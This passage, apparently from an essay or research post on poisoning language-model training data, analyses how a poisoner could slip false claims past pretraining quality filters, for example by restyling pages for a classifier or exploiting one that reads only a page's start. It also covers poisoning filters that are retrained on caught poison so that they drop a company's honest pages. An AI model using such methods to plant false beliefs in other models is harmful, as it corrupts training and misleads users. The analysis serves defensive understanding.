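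The mismatch between filter and model also exists for web text. A poisoner can rewrite a page in a style that a quality classifier scores highly and keep the false claim for the model to learn. But this changes far more of the document than nine bytes in a million, and nobody has measured how much such a rewrite weakens the poison's effect on a model. A classifier that reads only the start of a long page creates a simpler mismatch, which the developer can fix by scoring the page in sections.

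Bi-Iocane's use of false labels is harder to transfer to ordinary pretraining, where the model learns to predict text and there are no labels to falsify. The closest equivalent is a filter trained on another model's judgments, such as the FineWeb-Edu classifier. To influence it, a poisoner would have had to get pages into the small sample that Llama rated and get Llama to misjudge them.

Filters that developers keep retraining on newly caught poison are more exposed to poisoning. If an attack taught such a filter to reject a company's honest pages, it would be harder to notice than a similar attack on antivirus software. Customers will tell a software company when its program suddenly triggers antivirus warnings, but a company whose web pages disappear from a training set would probably never find out.
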